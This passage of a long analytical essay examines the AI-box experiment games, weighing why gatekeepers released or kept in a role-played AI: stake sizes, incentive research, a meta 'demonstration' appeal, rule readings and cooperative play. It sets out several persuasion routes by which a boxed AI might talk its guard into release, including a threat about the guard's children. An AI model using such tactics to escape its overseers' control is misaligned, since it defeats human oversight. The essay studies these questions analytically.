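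A series of games with outsiders would be much better evidence, and there may have been one. People remember a series that someone, apparently Justin Corwin, reported on SL4 in July 2002, in which the gatekeepers came from outside the community and most of them released the AI. Corwin was active on SL4 that May, when he posted *AI in &lt;what?&gt;* (2002), about the surroundings in which an AI should learn. Arenamontanus also links to an SL4 message from July 2002 and describes it as a sequel in which "some other guy" succeeded, which supports at least one win by somebody other than Yudkowsky. The author of the series, the number of games, the rules and the gatekeepers' backgrounds are unconfirmed, and the series may or may not be the 26 games that LessWrong credits to Corwin.

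If the recollection is accurate, it seriously weakens the selection explanation, because people who had never heard of Yudkowsky's worries could hardly have released the AI out of loyalty to those worries or because they already accepted his premises. But they may not have been determined to refuse, since someone who has never thought about AI has no position on boxing to defend and may see little harm in freeing a polite computer program in a story. Members of SL4 knew why a release might be a disaster, so they could have been harder to persuade than the general public.

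Tarwedge, pinkgothic's role-play partner, is the closest to an outsider among the gatekeepers in the better-documented games. His trouble finding his own arguments is close to what the third version predicts, and someone who had never subscribed to the SL4 mailing list could have had the same trouble. But he was playing against a friend, so his decision to release the AI isn't conclusive evidence of how a stranger would have behaved.

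## Small stakes and weak commitment

A gatekeeper with little reason to refuse may give in without much persuasion. On 8 July 2002, Finney asked what "motivation, or simulated motivation" the first two gatekeepers had for keeping the AI in, a phrase that covers both the real person's reasons for refusing and the fictional guard's. Both gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, but he wanted to know what repercussions they imagined if they changed their minds.

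The people playing the gatekeeper had very little at stake. McFadzean gave up $20 after about four hours, so refusing would have earned him roughly $5 an hour. Russell gave up $10 after at least two hours, so he would have earned at most $5 an hour. Both men had to admit publicly that they had lost, but they never had to say how. Yudkowsky notes in his protocol that this secrecy means neither player needs to worry about embarrassment over the AI's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy.

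The whole world might have been at stake for the fictional guard, but only if the gatekeeper imagined it that way. The written protocol does little to help him imagine it, because the AI player decides how the AI was built. A gatekeeper can't say that the programmers designed the AI to kill people unless the AI player has made that part of the story. Russell and McFadzean played before this rule existed, and nobody outside the games knows what disaster, if any, they had in mind.

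Not everyone thought $10 was too little. One forum reader quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* couldn't see why anyone would take the AI player seriously "when there's $10 to be had".

How much the sum matters depends on what the game was meant to prove. Clay Hambrick, a LessWrong commenter, called the boxes and gatekeepers largely irrelevant. He thought Yudkowsky's real claim was that he could get a person to act plainly against their own interest in two hours of chat, and that a transhuman AI could therefore do it too. On this reading, talking someone out of $10 is a much smaller feat than talking them out of $5,000. The impossibility claim doesn't depend on money, so even a $10 release refutes it. But a gatekeeper could fairly reply that they had meant a real AI and would have tried harder to keep one in.

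### Sorting the games by money

The fullest statement of the stakes explanation comes from one of the gatekeepers. In *Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about what Yudkowsky had accomplished, a commenter noted that the last three games had cash stakes over a hundred times larger than the first two. He suspected that "Russell and D. Alex" had been less indifferent to the money "than me". Russell is Russell Wallace, and only three people played for large sums, so the commenter must be Carl Shulman. He concluded that Yudkowsky had done well when the stakes were low or the player didn't care about the money, and had failed when the stakes were high.

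Shulman wrote elsewhere on LessWrong that he entered the game intending to be indifferent to the stakes, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He also thought that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game to win, whether money or status.

The five results only weakly support this theory. If the stakes made no difference, any three of the five games were equally likely to be the three that ended in release. There are ten ways to choose three games from five, and three of them include both low-stakes games, because the third release can be any of the three high-stakes games. The chance that both low-stakes games would be among the releases is therefore 3/10, which is not surprising. Even a theory that guaranteed this pattern would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 over the theory that stakes don't matter.

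The pattern fits the small-stakes explanation better if Shulman counts as a low-stakes player because he didn't care about the money. Then all three low-stakes gatekeepers released the AI and both of the others refused. Only one of the ten ways to choose three gatekeepers from five gives this result, so its probability is 1/10 if stakes don't matter, and the likelihood ratio in favor of the explanation can be as high as 10.

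The calculation assumes that someone sorted the players without looking at the outcomes, but Shulman sorted them after everyone knew the results. He was guessing about Wallace and D. Alex. He may well be right about himself, since he says he formed the intention before playing, though having lost thousands of dollars gives him some reason to say that he didn't mind. If we can infer that a gatekeeper was indifferent from the release itself, the theory will fit any set of results.

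The first three games ended in release and the last two in refusal, so anything that changed between the third game and the fourth would fit the results as well as indifference to money does.

Tuxedage's later games fit Shulman's theory. SoundLogic released the AI and lost an extra $40 by doing so. Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, who would each have lost an extra $450, both refused. Alexei said he had come close to losing, and $450 could easily decide a close game. But Wallace recalled never having been close to agreeing. If so, his money wasn't his only reason for refusing at the end, though it may have made him less receptive from the start.

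Small stakes aren't enough to make a gatekeeper release the AI. AI players usually lose, even though few of their games can have had thousands of dollars at stake.

### What else changed between the games

The stakes in Yudkowsky's games changed in kind as well as size. The first two gatekeepers gave up a payment they had not yet received, while the later ones risked their own money. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, a survey by Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's argument that potential losses influence people's decisions more than potential gains. McFadzean might have held out longer to avoid losing $20 than he did for the chance to earn it.

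In 2002, Yudkowsky had already suggested on his page that players who want to make the game harder for the AI player could replace the one-way payment with an even bet, in which each side risks money. None of his five games combined a small sum with a possible loss for the gatekeeper, or a large sum with a payment for refusing. So we can't tell from the results whether the size of the sum or the prospect of losing it mattered more.

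Yudkowsky's incentives changed too, since he now stood to win thousands of dollars instead of losing $10 or $20. People sometimes perform worse when more depends on the result. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) mentions that professional basketball players sink significantly fewer free throws in playoff games than during the regular season. Yudkowsky may have lost the last two games partly because he was trying too hard. That effect of the higher stakes would have been on the AI player, not on the gatekeepers.

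The players also differed in conviction, since Yudkowsky had judged the later ones to be merely curious. If weak conviction made people give in, the curious players should have been easy to persuade and McFadzean hard. Shulman's game fits this prediction, but the other four don't. So the record gives little support to the part of Finney's doubt that concerned belief, unless the money hid the effect of conviction.

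The two refusals may not be independent, given how hard Yudkowsky took losing. If he hadn't recovered from losing to Wallace when he played D. Alex, the first refusal partly caused the second. Shulman instead thought Yudkowsky became overconfident after beating him and accepted challenges he should have turned down. People who offered to risk thousands of dollars after hearing of several releases may also have been unusually sure of themselves.

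Yudkowsky agrees that the high-stakes games were harder. In the exchange with Shulman, he expected people he approached himself to be even harder to persuade, since they would mind losing the money more than someone who had proposed the bet. But he thought he had a decent chance of winning again if someone offered him enough money to play and the gatekeeper believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

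### What higher pay does to people

Economists have studied the effect of stakes in far more than five games. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared the effects of no, low and high performance-based pay. They did not choose the studies at random and they describe the review as an informed essay, but it covers a wide range of tasks. The most common result was that pay made no difference to average performance. When it did, going from no pay to low pay usually mattered more than going from low pay to high pay.

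This casts some doubt on the stakes explanation, because the $10 handicap was already a small payment. If the general pattern held in the AI-box game, $10 should have provided much of the motivation that money can, and raising the stakes to $5,000 should have added little.

The general pattern may not apply here, because most of those tasks had a correct answer. Releasing the AI is more like a choice about what one wants, and Camerer and Hogarth found that real money often changes such choices. In one experiment, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer, but only 9% bought it when they had to pay. People also act more generously and take more risks when the choice is hypothetical. They seem to have other goals, such as looking kind or bold, which they pursue less when doing so costs them money. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake could be generous to a fictional AI at little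 cost.

Boredom may also have mattered more because the stakes were small. In another group of experiments, people bet repeatedly on which of two lights would come on. If the red light comes on 60% of the time at random, the most profitable strategy is to bet on red every time, but people often bet on the other colour for variety. When the payments rose, they tolerated more boredom and bet on red more often. Typing "no" for four hours must be similarly tedious, and with only $20 at stake, McFadzean may have preferred a more interesting ending.

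In the experiment in the review that most resembles holding out against an AI player, female students kept a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear. Some earned $2 for lasting four minutes and $1 for each further minute. The paid students endured more pain, so even small sums can help people hold out. Teaching students to cope with the pain had a comparable effect, which suggests that a prepared gatekeeper might resist as well as a well-paid one.

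Larger sums have been most revealing in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject insulting offers, giving up money to act on a feeling. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether they still do this when it becomes expensive. According to a blog outline of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), the experimenters ran the game in Indian villages and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000. They nudged the first players towards unfair offers, since they would otherwise have had too few to study. When the sum was about a year's income, only one of 24 second players rejected the offer. When it was about a month's income, more than a quarter still did, though each gave up only the share offered, not the whole sum.

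A gatekeeper who releases the AI also gives up money for some other reason, such as pity, curiosity or a sense that he has lost the argument. If he resembles the villagers, the loss of $10 won't stop him, the loss of a year's income almost certainly will, and a loss in between might. The later gatekeepers probably faced a loss in between, because Yudkowsky had checked that they could afford to lose. One release and two refusals is about what we should expect from them.

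Other experiments weaken this comparison. Karagözoğlu and Urhan found no consistent effect of stakes across the bargaining studies they surveyed. In one of these, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had people in Slovakia bargain over sums worth 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Players receiving offers rejected 17.1% of them at the lowest stakes, 12.1% at the middle level and 8.8% at the highest. But this effect developed only as people played repeatedly. Beginners responded the same way at every level, and as far as we know, Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were all beginners.

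The decision to release an AI also involves trust. Economists measure trust with a game in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some of it back. In *Does stake size matter in trust games*, a study from rural Bangladesh, people sent a smaller share of their money as the stakes rose, but most still sent a substantial fraction even when the stakes were very large.

Money seems to do least for the quality of people's reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong, such as working out how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive test when the disease is rare. Some could earn $1.30 for a right answer and others $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The students playing for $130 took about 40% longer. But in five of the six tasks they made errors about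 as often as the students playing for $1.30, and even at the highest pay between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. Sixty-eight researchers had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

The contrast between these experiments helps to separate two reasons for a release. If a gatekeeper gave in because he couldn't find the flaw in a bad argument, a bigger bet would probably have made him think for longer and still miss it. If he gave in because he felt sorry for the AI or wanted to see what would happen, a bigger bet could well have stopped him. So if high stakes are why Wallace and D. Alex kept the AI in the box, the early releases probably happened more because the gatekeepers were willing to let the AI out than because they reasoned badly. However, a gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake can also decide in advance to ignore every argument, so high stakes could prevent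 a release even if he couldn't find the flaw.

### Stakes in the story and stakes in life

One reader took Shulman's remarks about indifference as an admission that he hadn't taken the game seriously. The reader argued that Shulman was playing a man who guarded a potentially dangerous AI, so his character had very high stakes regardless of the money. This is the obvious answer to Finney, but it works only if people feel a character's stakes as their own.

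Camerer and Hogarth quote an early warning from Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics. Smith accepted that experimenters can sometimes get good results by telling people to imagine they are making a profit, but he thought such imaginary values were likely to be "weak, erratic", and that the effort of playing would easily outweigh them. Camerer and Hogarth reply that his evidence came from long, repetitive market experiments, where people get bored, and that nobody had shown the same thing as firmly for other tasks. Tarwedge, who forgot the clock, evidently felt the fiction strongly, but other gatekeepers may have felt it much less.

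Adding real money can also make the game less realistic. Another commenter replied to Shulman's critic that a bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even if he comes to believe that release would be best for the fictional world. A real guard who believed this about the real world would have no such reason. The commenter concluded that the game is most realistic with no money at stake, provided that the gatekeeper can truly imagine himself in the guard's position. Finney doubted that gatekeepers could do this.

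*Discussion* contains the same disagreement. One participant inferred from the results that people become mostly immune to Yudkowsky once they feel some real fear. Another answered that a real guard has more to fear than a role-player but also much more to gain, since he would probably want to release an AI that was friendly. Shulman accepted that real stakes could push a guard either way. A real guard would face real penalties for releasing the AI, but the benefits it offered him would also be real. In the $5,000 games, only the penalty was real. The gatekeeper would lose the money if he released the AI, but he knew that it could not deliver any cure it promised. Those games therefore probably make people look more resistant than a real guard would be. The $10 games may make them look less resistant, because the gatekeeper had nothing serious to fear.

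It is also unclear how strongly a real guard would feel the danger. Losing $5,000 is certain, immediate and personal, while a catastrophe caused by a released AI is uncertain, distant and impersonal until it happens. The AI would also keep telling the guard that it wouldn't happen. If the AI offered to save his sick child, the benefit might seem much closer than the risk. People can be more careful with their savings than with a remote danger to everyone, so a guard with the world at stake might behave more like McFadzean than like Wallace.

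Hambrick gives a further reason not to rely on high stakes in his comment. He points out that people have always fallen for scams, seductions and brainwashing, and the victims often lose far more than $5,000. He thought the AI-box game was hard for the AI player because time was short, the conversation was by text, and the gatekeeper was certain he had nothing to gain by giving in. A real AI might have months to talk, and its guard would have plenty to gain.

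Low stakes also don't explain why the early gatekeepers let the AI out. They can explain why a gatekeeper didn't fight harder to keep it in, but someone who doesn't care about the result has no reason to release it either. McFadzean stayed well past the minimum time and then gave in, so something must have made release seem worth more to him than $20 and the satisfaction of being right.

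## An appeal to the value of the demonstration

One popular guess is that Yudkowsky stopped arguing as the AI and argued instead that a release would persuade people to take AI risk seriously. If McFadzean cared about that risk, this would have mattered far more to him than the $20 at stake, and it wouldn't have required him to sympathize with a fictional prisoner.

### The argument, premise by premise

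A reader called Michael G.R. proposed a version of this appeal in October 2008, in the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!*. The AI player first explains how easily a badly designed AI could destroy the world. He then argues that research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that reliably wants what is good for people, would improve humanity's chances, and that even a tiny improvement is very valuable. Finally, he points out that people building AI will look back on this experiment, and that if they learn a guard released a mere human, they will realise that they could end up releasing something much cleverer. Michael G.R. had only just thought of this argument, but another reader admitted that it would probably persuade them to release the AI.

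A later commenter on the same essay set out the premises more fully:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will probably build an AI that can improve itself.
2. Such an AI would be extremely dangerous.
3. A superhuman AI could always get its guard to release it, by means that no human player has, such as proof of a coming disaster that only it can prevent.
4. If a well-known test ends in a refusal, more people will believe that boxes are safe.
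5. The harm this could do to humanity far outweighs $10.
6. The gatekeeper should therefore pretend that Yudkowsky persuaded him, and never tell anyone how.

Arepo posted a shorter version in July 2011 on the forum Felicifia, crediting it to a friend. In this version, the gatekeeper doesn't want anyone to create AI, so he should do whatever makes its creation less likely. A release would help by seeming to show that even the best-guarded AI is dangerous. Arepo thought the first premise was far from clear but found the other two hard to resist. The first premise would also have been hard to accept on SL4, where many people hoped for superhuman AI and Yudkowsky himself wanted to build it. Michael G.R.'s version suits that audience better, because the gatekeeper only has to want AI's builders to take care.

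An SL4 subscriber would probably have accepted the first two premises of the longer version before the game began. The fifth follows easily from the fourth. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks his announcement will reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With six billion people alive, that saves six lives on average, which is worth more than $10 to nearly anyone.

The fourth premise is much weaker. A message to a mailing list would have to influence people who might build an AI decades later, and the known reactions are not encouraging. Some of the forum readers whom Yudkowsky quotes suspected a fake. The reader who offered him 20-to-1 odds knew only about his wins at the time, and became more sceptical of his ability after learning about the losses. Even if the premise is false, the appeal could work as long as the gatekeeper believed it during the game, and the gatekeeper was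 talking to someone who had designed the game to change people's minds.

### Why readers suspect it

Most of the AI's arguments stop working once the gatekeeper says that there is no AI and asks for his money, but the demonstration appeal works just as well. The article *AI-Box Experiment* on RationalWiki, an online encyclopedia written by sceptics, lists this as the advantage of what it calls the "meta-experiment argument". The disadvantage it lists is that the gatekeeper has to expect the Singularity or think that publicity for the subject is good. That would rule out most people, but probably very few subscribers to SL4.

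An AI player could also appeal to the game's importance just to get the gatekeeper to engage. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested telling the gatekeeper that the game has serious consequences, so he should play it properly instead of repeatedly saying no. Another suggested getting him to agree that refusing to engage would go against the spirit of the bet. The AI player could then return to the story and try to win there. This is easier to believe than the full appeal, because the gatekeeper only has to want a fair test. If it happened, though, it would explain only why he listened, and whatever the AI player said next would have to explain the release.

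The secrecy also seems to fit this explanation. The demonstration would lose its effect on the public once people learned how Yudkowsky had persuaded the gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper who accepted the appeal would have his own reason to keep quiet. Arepo thought the explanation would also account for Yudkowsky's refusal to reveal his argument, since anyone who saw it would notice that it doesn't apply to a real AI.

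But there are other good reasons for secrecy. Yudkowsky's own was that people who read a transcript would decide that they would have resisted. Garret (2008) suggested another in *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, after playing the AI and losing. He had come to see the game as improvised drama, which affects people less when they already know the plot. Yudkowsky also made secrecy a condition of the first game before anyone had played. He may have been planning to appeal to the value of the demonstration, but he would have wanted the same condition for either of the other reasons.

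The theory also makes the gatekeepers' silence hard to interpret. A critic told the commenter who had listed the premises that nobody who believed the argument should have posted it, because reading it would prepare future gatekeepers. The commenter replied that a public test can only pass or fail, whereas publishing one argument that might work on some gatekeepers has a negligible effect on the danger from AI, or even a good one. That seems right, but a gatekeeper who had been won over by the appeal would be in a different position from the commenter, and would have reason to deny that it had worked.

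### Whether the rules allowed it

The rules forbid the AI player to "offer any real-world considerations" to persuade the gatekeeper. The wording is ambiguous because a "consideration" can be either something of value that one side of a contract gives the other or, in everyday English, a reason.

On the narrow reading, the rule bans only benefits and threats that come from the AI player. All of Yudkowsky's examples, from the $100 to the thugs, fit this reading. The rule also ends by excluding "material stakes" other than the handicap, and public opinion about AI isn't a material stake in any ordinary sense. The commenter who listed the premises admitted that the appeal arguably breaks the rule, but argued in its defense that the AI player offers nothing and is "merely pointing out things that already exist." The reader who had conceded to Michael G.R. agreed, and added that the gatekeeper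 is allowed to drop out of character, so talking about the real world can't be against the spirit of the game.

That last argument is weak. Yudkowsky lets the gatekeeper drop out of character to resist, but that doesn't mean the AI player may do the same to win.

On the broad reading, the AI player may not use any real consequence as a reason for release. A commenter who objected to Michael G.R.'s theory read the rule this way, and thought that stepping outside the story violates the spirit of the experiment in any case. Yudkowsky's explanation of the rule supports this view. He calls bribes and thugs creative solutions but says they are not what the game is testing. He wanted to test whether a transhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and an argument that starts by admitting there is no AI hardly tests that.

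A commenter on Tuxedage's account of his 2013 game guessed that AI players win with a kind of real-world blackmail. The player says that the Singularity is near and that the gatekeeper's children will suffer horribly in it unless he commits to releasing every AI, including this fictional one. The narrow reading would allow this too, because the player isn't offering to do anything to the children. The commenter didn't expect it to work on anyone who, like him, doubted the Singularity was coming.

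The rule's wording therefore supports the narrow reading, although its purpose supports the broad one. The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules, so one who liked the appeal could have allowed it. If Yudkowsky had won the first two games with the demonstration appeal and thought it was cheating, he then chose to publish a rule he had broken and claim he had kept it. The commenter who listed the premises doubted he would do this, and so didn't believe he had used the argument.

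### What the players said

Yudkowsky seemed to deny using this appeal when he said that he won "the hard way", without violating the spirit of the experiment. A commenter on *the hardcore ai box experiment*, a LessWrong post proposing a stricter version of the game, suggested that the hidden logs might contain a bribe or an appeal to the value of the demonstration. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had denied both, but added that he would be expected to deny them whether or not the denial was true.

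This is a fair reason to give the denial less weight, but its vagueness is a bigger problem. Someone who read the rule narrowly could use the appeal and then honestly say that he had respected the spirit of the game. Silas, another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, proposed a version of the appeal, and Wallace replied in 2008 that there had been no "cheap tricks" and that both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol. Silas answered that nobody outside the game could tell what Wallace counted as a cheap trick. Garret thought that Silas's version complied with both the spirit and the letter.

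The players' remarks on other subjects are more useful. When readers asked about the money, Wallace recalled being so immersed that he would probably have worked an earthquake into the scene before leaving his keyboard. That sounds much more like a man playing a guard than like two people discussing how to present a result to the public. But Wallace refused to release the AI, and Yudkowsky may have played the earlier games differently.

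Yudkowsky's comments on his own ethics also count against this explanation. He wrote that he had run the first experiment partly to find out whether he had an ability that he could never test in real life. He stopped partly because he was practising skills he didn't think he should practise, and had begun to doubt that his opponents understood what they were consenting to. These worries would be strange if he had only asked his opponents to help with a public warning.

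Garret noticed the same difficulty in 2008. He saw nothing unethical in the appeal, so he concluded that either Yudkowsky had done something else or Yudkowsky's qualms were part of an act. After talking to Yudkowsky, Garret wrote in a later comment on his own blog that he now believed Yudkowsky had used a straightforward argument to convince the gatekeeper that letting the AI out would be a good thing, though Yudkowsky didn't believe this himself. This is Garret's inference, and he doesn't report that Yudkowsky confirmed it. If he is right, the argument was probably not the demonstration appeal, because Yudkowsky certainly believed that people needed to be warned about boxing.

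### Whether it would move a believer in boxes

Yudkowsky's early opponents thought boxing could work, so they should have regarded the lesson of a public release as false and had no wish to spread it.

Suppose, though, that a gatekeeper is only 90% sure that boxes work. A warning might save everyone if he is wrong about boxes and do little harm if he is right. But the harm depends on what people do once they stop trusting boxes. If they add other safeguards, the warning does little harm. If they decide that boxes are pointless and run their AI without one, a gatekeeper who was right about boxing has made the world more dangerous. Someone who considers boxing the best protection available has good reason to fear that outcome.

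The usual reply is that Yudkowsky could first have talked the gatekeeper out of believing that a box would contain an AI, and then made the appeal. DanielLC objected to Arepo on Felicifia that if Yudkowsky could do that, he wouldn't need the experiment. Arepo replied that the experiment was aimed at everyone who would hear about it, not just the gatekeeper.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay sharpened DanielLC's objection, arguing that if Yudkowsky had an extremely compelling argument against boxing, he would have published it. The commenter allowed an exception if the argument might be persuasive but wrong, since Yudkowsky could then use it in the game but would consider it unethical to use when speaking as himself. But the commenter found this a bit too clever to fit Yudkowsky's statement that there was no special trick.

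A simpler answer is that Yudkowsky could have converted McFadzean without any secret argument to publish. He had already published his case against boxing, and people kept telling him that they could always say no. But an argument that fails on a mailing list may succeed in four hours of private conversation, where the AI player can deal with each objection as it comes up and the gatekeeper has to keep replying.

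McFadzean would then have given up the impossibility claim before he agreed to the release. He could also have honestly told the list that he had changed his mind about boxing. Such a statement would have been less dramatic than an unexplained release and would probably have impressed fewer people, so a gatekeeper who cared about both honesty and AI risk would have had to choose between them.

### What the refusals suggest

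On first hearing of the experiment, one commenter assumed that Yudkowsky had appealed to the value of the demonstration. He thought this less likely after learning more about the set-up, but more likely after learning that some of the games had failed, because he would expect the appeal to work some of the time. The failures are evidence against a trick that works on everyone, but they don't favour this appeal over other fallible methods, such as arousing pity for the AI.

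The stakes make the refusals harder to explain. A gatekeeper who gives up $10 to save an expected six lives should usually give up $5,000 to save them too. The appeal could still have failed if Wallace and D. Alex cared less about AI risk than the others, or thought one more announcement would make no difference when at least two releases were already public.

Yudkowsky's handling of the later results also fits the theory poorly. He never added the last three games to his page, so he did little to advertise Shulman's release, and in 2008 he voluntarily told his readers about both refusals. If he had been persuading gatekeepers to give up thousands of dollars for the sake of public opinion, he would probably have publicized the release and kept quiet about the refusals.

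There is also a little evidence from a later AI player. After Tuxedage beat SoundLogic, a reader asked him to publish some of his weaker arguments. He replied that many of them were already public and linked to several pages, including a blog post by Michael G.R. setting out his theory. So Tuxedage apparently knew about the demonstration appeal and didn't consider it one of his most effective arguments. But it may have been less useful to him than to Yudkowsky, because Tuxedage's opponents already believed that they could lose to a real AI.

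### Making the appeal in character

An AI player who wants to obey the broad reading of the rule can make the appeal within the story, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described. The AI tells its guard that in the early days of AI research, people must have argued about whether a superhuman AI could talk its way out of a box, and would have tested this with role-players. The person playing the guard would have reasoned much as the real guard is reasoning now, so if the real guard decides on release, the role-player probably did too. More of the possible worlds will then be ones in which people heeded the warning and built a safe AI.

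Within the story, this is a terrible argument. The role-players' game is long over, and the guard can influence it only in the sense that the parties to an acausal trade influence each other. He would also be risking the world he lives in to improve the result of an old game. The argument makes much more sense to the person playing the guard, because he will notice that he is in a game like the one described and that his own result is about to become public.

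The AI in the story never mentions the real players, so the variant technically follows the rule. The variant's inventor admitted it still looked like a way around the barrier between the story and the real world, and more like the "super-clever special trick" that Yudkowsky said he hadn't used. Another commenter thought the rules would allow it but that it wasn't very convincing.

### Deciding to release and agreeing to report a release

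People who think Yudkowsky may have used the appeal disagree about whether it would have spoiled the experiment. One commenter on his essay called it cheating but argued that Yudkowsky would still have convinced his opponent that gatekeepers are fallible, "which was the point of the experiment". Silas didn't consider it cheating. He thought the game tested whether a clever opponent could find a convincing argument that the gatekeeper hadn't anticipated, and the result's effect on the public is such an argument.

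A critic answered with a parody in which a scientist fakes results showing that he has cloned Sasquatch, the legendary ape-man, and then says this is honest on a higher level because he meant to show that it could be done. The critic objected that an experiment is supposed to test a claim, and that believing the claim doesn't excuse faking the result, but did not think that Yudkowsky had cheated.

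The two sides are partly talking about different events. In one, the gatekeeper decides within the game to let the AI out because he thinks news of the release will do good. In the other, he never lets the AI out but agrees to say that he did.

Suppose a drinks company running a taste test tells a volunteer that if its cola wins, the publicity will raise money for a hospital. If she then chooses that cola, the company can truthfully report her choice, but the choice is almost no evidence of how the cola tastes. If she chooses the rival cola and agrees to let the company record the opposite, the company has falsified the data.

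The versions of the appeal differ in whether the gatekeeper really decides to release the AI or only agrees to report a release. Michael G.R. and Arepo's friend both want the gatekeeper to let the AI out. The longer version ends with the gatekeeper pretending to have been persuaded, which is much closer to a false report. DanielLC objected that the demonstration appeal would require Yudkowsky and every gatekeeper to lie, and that Yudkowsky was extremely averse to lying. This objection is good against an agreed report but weaker against a real decision, because a gatekeeper who had decided to release the AI could truthfully write "I let Eliezer out of the box", even though readers would misunderstand why.

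In practice, a real release differs little from a pretended one, because there is no box and the gatekeeper releases the AI just by saying so. The difference depends on whether the gatekeeper made that move in the game and accepted that he had lost, or whether both players understood that the AI was still inside.

If the gatekeeper only agreed to report that he had released the AI, the critic is right. Yudkowsky would have persuaded him to mislead the public, but nobody would have released the AI, even within the role-play. The gatekeeper might sincerely have come to believe that guards are fallible, but his belief would not demonstrate that they are.

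If the gatekeeper really decided to release the AI, calling the result a fabrication goes too far. Yudkowsky would have used an argument the gatekeeper hadn't foreseen to get him to do something he had firmly resolved not to do, so Silas has a point. But the argument works only because the release is harmless. A real AI can't tell its guard that nothing dangerous is in the box and that opening it will teach other people to be careful. The reader who conceded to Michael G.R. also couldn't see how to adapt the argument for a real AI. The gatekeeper would have been wrong about his own resolve, but he would have given up only a small sum and some pride, for a cause he believed in. The public, who didn't know his reason, would assume that he had given way to the AI.

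The commenter who listed the premises argued that even an unfair win by this appeal would be some evidence that boxes fail. The appeal works only on someone who accepts that boxes fail, and it is easier to convince people of this if it is true. The evidence would be weak, since a skilled talker with four hours can convince people of many things that aren't true.

Some of the later games show signs of a real decision. SoundLogic said after some thought that he no longer endorsed letting the AI out, which would be odd if he had never decided to do it. Leotal had also read the log of that game and would have seen any agreement in it to fake the result. In the comments on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch promised that the players hadn't fudged anything and that Ra "really did convince me". The only evidence from the 2002 games is the signed announcements, and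 Russell and McFadzean could have sent the same sentence whether their decisions were real or faked.

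## Cooperative play, curiosity and false reports

A gatekeeper could also have announced a release without being convinced about either the AI or the public value of the result. He may have gone along with the story because that is how he plays such games, or because he wanted to see what would happen or to stop playing. He may also have reported a release that never took place.

### Playing along with the story

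In July 2002, Anders Sandberg told the SL4 list that his role-playing group might let the AI out too easily. In their last session, they had accepted an offer from a superhuman character with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky answered that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning. Sandberg replied that experienced players don't need winners and losers. One of his players had just played Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, with aims unrelated to those of the other characters. The group was interested in what would happen when the characters' aims collided.

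A gatekeeper who plays cooperatively asks what the guard would do, or what would make a good scene, instead of trying to keep the AI in. A scene in which the guard just says no for four hours would be dull.

The written protocol requires the gatekeeper to accept whatever cure or test result the AI player supplies. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* pointed out that the AI player can declare that the world's best scientists have checked the AI's reasoning and found no flaw. A gatekeeper who stays inside the story may be told that every check he thinks of has been passed, until he has no objections left. Sandberg's version would have been stricter, allowing the humans to spend years examining any code the AI gave them.

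Even within the story, an inspection that finds nothing wrong with the AI proves little, because Yudkowsky's protocol has the players assume that the AI can rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. The rules oblige the gatekeeper to accept the AI player's facts, but not to conclude that he should release the AI. He can take a cure the AI offers and still keep the AI in the box, or step out of the story altogether.

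Any pressure on the gatekeeper to accept the conclusion as well has to come from his own idea of good play. In one LessWrong thread, for example, a commenter wrote that a gatekeeper who wins just by saying no is only pretending to role-play. Another objected that this meant playing only against people who weren't trying to win.

The game that pinkgothic published shows that habits of cooperative play can help the gatekeeper as well as the AI. pinkgothic was used to letting characters lose, and often preferred it. pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, was so invested in his role that he found it hard to step outside it. But he used the role to resist, treating the AI as a mere prototype, keeping it busy with questions and declining to discuss his own ethics. Though no rule required it, pinkgothic felt bound to answer to keep the story flowing, and lost the initiative for most of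 two hours. The power to declare that a proof exists came up only once, instead of typing out the contents of two books, and pinkgothic didn't think it affected the outcome. Right after the release, Tarwedge sent a drawn-out swear word by private message, which would be odd if he had chosen that ending for the story's sake.

Datawitch's game is also hard to explain by saying that the gatekeeper cooperated. Datawitch had planned to break character, or to admit that the AI was right and still refuse to release it. When a commenter suggested that a gatekeeper who doesn't use such tactics is arguably not playing in good faith, Datawitch replied that breaking character had been the main plan and the reason losing had seemed impossible.

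Another reader of that account said that to beat a gatekeeper like themselves, the AI player should first get the gatekeeper so absorbed in the fiction that they make decisions in character, and then appeal to their sense of morality. If this happened to Datawitch or to McFadzean, the AI player brought about the cooperative play, so it counts as real persuasion. Cooperative play is a rival explanation only if the gatekeeper arrived intending to play along.

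A transcript could show whether a gatekeeper came to play along or was drawn in by the AI player. A gatekeeper who came to play along would speak as the guard from the start, accept whatever the AI player supplied and never try a flat refusal, while one who was drawn in would begin by stonewalling and gradually stop. The first half hour would therefore probably be more informative than the release itself.

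### The wish to be a good subject

Psychologists have long worried that volunteers in experiments do what they think the experimenter wants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had been asked for a favour tended to respond "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment tended to respond "Where?"

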